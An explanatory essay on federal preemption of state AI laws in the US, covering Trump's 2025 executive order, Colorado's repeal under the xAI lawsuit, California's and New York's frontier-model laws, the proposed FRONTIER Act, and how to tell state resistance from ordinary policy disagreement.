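Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme, and Congress can expressly provide in a statute that it displaces state rules on the same subject. Courts can also find that a statute does so implicitly, for example because no one could obey both it and the state rule.

A federal rule can be a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and most states require more. The 1978 law that deregulated airlines is a ceiling, since it stops states from regulating fares. If Congress gave AI developers 15 days to report a serious accident and New York gave them three, companies would still have to meet New York's deadline under a federal floor, but a ceiling would void it.

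An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can displace state law only through powers that Congress or the Constitution has given the president. Lawyers at Baker Botts note that Trump's order on state AI laws does not itself invalidate any of them. Even an act of Congress that simply banned state AI laws would invite a challenge, because under the anticommandeering rule a preempting statute has to regulate private parties.

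### Two defeats in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the provision. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December, technology companies and the White House tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports.

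Officials from many states and both parties objected together to federal preemption of state AI laws, and the Senate was receptive. In 1798, by contrast, no other legislature joined Kentucky and Virginia in opposing the Sedition Act.

### The order of December 2025

Trump signed his order on 11 December 2025, days after the second defeat. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reports that some Republican governors and conservatives saw his approach as a giveaway to AI companies at the expense of states' rights. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives several agencies work to do:

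- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, which it did on 9 January 2026.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and restrict remaining federal broadband money for states that have them (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025)).
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had 90 days to explain when federal law overrides a state law that makes AI models alter truthful answers.

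The legal theories behind the order are shaky. One is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork came from out of state. The FTC published only a proposed statement, in July 2026, four months late. Even a final one would only set out the agency's reading of the law, which judges could reject.

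On 20 March 2026 the White House went back to Congress with *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. According to Biometric Update's summary, states could keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and general laws that prevent fraud and protect children. They could not regulate AI development, which the administration calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

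### Colorado

Trump's order singled out a 2024 Colorado law that required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the law. The Justice Department joined the case, *xAI v. Weiser*, on xAI's side on 24 April. Enforcement went on hold, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled on whether the original was constitutional.

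A state can rationally give up a law even when it expects to win in court. Suppose a strong law is worth 100 to a state's leaders, a weaker one is worth 60, and losing in court would leave them with nothing. They have a 70 percent chance of winning, but legal fees, delay and the risk to federal grants impose a burden worth 15. Fighting is then worth 70 − 15 = 55, so they would accept the weaker law. If the burden were only 5, fighting would be worth 65 and they would go to court. The federal government can therefore change the outcome by making the fight more burdensome, without improving its legal argument.

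Colorado was also a reluctant defender of its AI law. Polis voiced reservations when he signed it in 2024, and businesses lobbied against it from the beginning. In August 2025, before Trump's order, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Federal pressure probably sped up a retreat already under way, so Colorado's experience is weak evidence that a state committed to its law would retreat too.

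When Illinois won its case over the National Guard, the administration also ended its deployment in California. Colorado's repeal, by contrast, left no ruling for another state to cite, and the Justice Department can use the same untested arguments again. A defeat in court might not have had that disadvantage.

### What California and New York require

California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law defines such a risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

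New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, about a week after Trump's order. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares both laws with the federal FRONTIER Act, as described in the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

| | California | New York | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety plan | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years |
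| Who receives incident reports | State emergency office | New office in the state's financial regulator | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who ask |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |

Both state laws were evidently still standing in July, since Trahan's summary names them, along with a newer Illinois law, as examples of laws the bill would displace. Congress has passed nothing since then that would displace them. Illinois legislators had passed their frontier bill almost unanimously despite Trump's threats. Its sponsor told the Associated Press that the state is "pretty independent," in a story carried by Fortune (2026).

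States preempt too. California's law forbids its own cities and counties to add rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 two members of the House, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the draft disastrous in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed passing the draft as written but described a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers as "an excellent first step".

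The two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, and the House referred it to committees on 23 July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Its preemption is narrower. States could not make their own rules for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, but they could still regulate how people and companies use AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the remaining preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

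The July bill is tougher in several ways than the state laws it would replace. It would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years, to have a licensed outside organization continuously assess their safety. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and for renewable periods of 90 days after a written finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court.

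On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the bill's text to follow, as Targeted News Service reports.

Neither a federal ceiling nor a federal floor would be easy to enact. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and Democrats will then control the Senate, with as many as 56 seats according to a November letter from Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026). Democrats could block a ceiling, and Trump could veto a floor. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) had already argued in June that preemption would require a deal between the parties.

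### The case for a single rule

A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it cannot easily build a different one for each state. If California requires a change in how developers train models, people in Ohio get the changed model too, although they have no vote in California. This is the best argument for a single federal rule, because it rests on the same principle of self-government that states invoke against the federal government. A federal minimum that states could exceed would not solve the problem, since the strictest large state would still set the rule for everyone.

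The national-market argument for preemption is close to Weingast's common-market condition. Differing state rules also cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. If complying with each state's law costs $100,000 a year, twenty such laws cost $2 million, which is 20 percent of revenue for a company with $10 million in revenue and 0.04 percent for one with $5 billion. In the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, the bill's supporters promise uniform standards that leave smaller companies alone. But California and New York already reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The cost argument is much stronger against laws like Colorado's original one, which also covered many businesses that used AI without developing it.

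Supporters of a single national rule also argue that delays at home would help Chinese developers catch up. This objection has less force against the California and New York laws, which mainly require companies to write down what they do and report accidents. It would be serious against a law that made companies get a state's permission before releasing a model. The national government does have classified knowledge that states lack, which is needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon.

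### The case for the states

Congress has had years to write a national AI rule. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September 2026 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

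State laws have also given Congress provisions to copy. New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez told Pluribus News that she wants the states to be "idea beds" for federal legislation, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that they are trying various approaches. The FRONTIER Act supports this, since its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, its billion-dollar damage figure and its published safety plans all appeared earlier in California's law. But states can offer such lessons only if their laws differ, and New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's.

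The argument most relevant to central capture is that no single office can cancel fifty sets of state rules. Under the July bill, one new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed federal rules, receive the incident reports and license the outside assessors. The under secretary could raise the size thresholds, releasing companies from the rules, but could not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to act, and the states probably could not fill the gap. State attorneys general could sue companies for breaking the federal rules, which is a safeguard against an administration that refuses to enforce them, but they could do little if the administration had weakened the rules first.

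Preemption thus matters most when the national government is itself the problem. Under an honest and competent administration, the July bill might well protect people better than the present state laws. Federal minimum standards that states could exceed would keep most of that benefit and let states act if the administration changed, but they would also let the largest states set the standard for the country in practice.

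### Resistance or ordinary disagreement

Most state AI laws have nothing to do with central capture. Legislators in Republican and Democratic states have restricted how chatbots talk to children because parents are worried, and the administration wants to exempt child-protection laws from preemption. A governor may describe any dispute with Washington as resistance to tyranny, so deciding which disputes count as resistance requires a criterion.

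A state is resisting a step toward capture if a complete win for Washington in the dispute would make people in the national government harder to remove, investigate or overrule. If the only result would be a different policy, the dispute is an ordinary disagreement. Asking whether the state would take the same position with its own party in the White House helps to check its motives.

Colorado's discrimination law is a case of ordinary disagreement. If the law had disappeared, some job applicants would have lost protection, but the president would have been no harder to remove. A state's refusal to give its voter rolls to the Justice Department is much closer to resistance, because the rolls could affect who wins the next election.

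California's and New York's frontier laws are harder to classify. Legislators wrote them with accidents and weapons in mind, and members of both parties could support them under any president. But they also require companies to report stolen models and loss of control to state officials, whom the president cannot dismiss. If a national government and an AI company ever concealed such an event together, a state office might be the first outside body to learn of it, though only if the company or an employee were willing to report it. This reporting requirement passes the test, and it is among the provisions that the July FRONTIER Act would displace.

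The test can also give different answers for a state's law and for the methods the federal government uses against it. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, Trump set out to discourage the same laws with lawsuits and threats to withhold broadband money. If presidents can regularly use such methods to get what Congress has refused them, Congress becomes a weaker check on the president, whatever the state laws are about. A state that keeps its hiring rules despite such threats is therefore helping to protect the power of Congress, even though its disagreement with the federal government is an ordinary one about hiring.
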